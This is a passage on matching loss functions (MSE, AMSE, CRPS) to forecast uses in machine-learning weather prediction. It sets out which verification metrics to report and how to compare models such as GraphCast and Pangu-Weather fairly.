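The choice of loss should start from what people will do with the forecast.

| Use | Loss to start with | Result that should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average error at each place | MSE, or mean absolute error if costs rise in proportion to the error | The same error measure, on independent observations |
| One realistic map | AMSE | Coherence and a spatial score, with an amplitude ratio near 1 |
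| Warnings of extremes | CRPS with a term for spatial scale | A threshold-weighted score over all cases |
| Input to another model | AMSE, or MSE if only the largest scales matter | The skill of the receiving model |
| Probabilities | CRPS with a term for spatial scale | CRPS, and whether spread matches error |

A service that can't run an ensemble can still issue warnings from a deterministic model by recalibrating its forecasts on past cases. For a single map, one member of an ensemble is a poor substitute for a model trained on AMSE. Separovic and colleagues found that at day 5, single members of FourCastNet 3, which NVIDIA trained on CRPS, had lower coherence at every scale than GEML trained on MSE. The version of GEML trained on AMSE still had roughly the same coherence as the MSE version by then.

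Developers should then report RMSE, amplitude ratio, coherence, a spatial score and an extremes score together, at several lead times, because any one of them can be misleading on its own. If RMSE and the amplitude ratio both fall while coherence stays the same, the model has probably only become smoother. An amplitude ratio near 1 is not evidence of a better model if coherence has dropped, since random noise can have the right spectrum. The spatial score can be the fractions skill score, if it includes thresholds for heavy rain. The extremes score should cover every case, including those where nothing extreme happened, and should be reported with the numbers of misses and false alarms. If the models differ in sharpness, developers should also report the optimal smoothing check with the RMSE.

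A fair comparison also requires the models to start from the same data and be scored on the same grid against the same truth. When Gneiting and colleagues compared HRES with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that started from ERA5, the ranking for surface temperature depended on whether they used ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth. At many grid points, the difference from HRES was not statistically significant.
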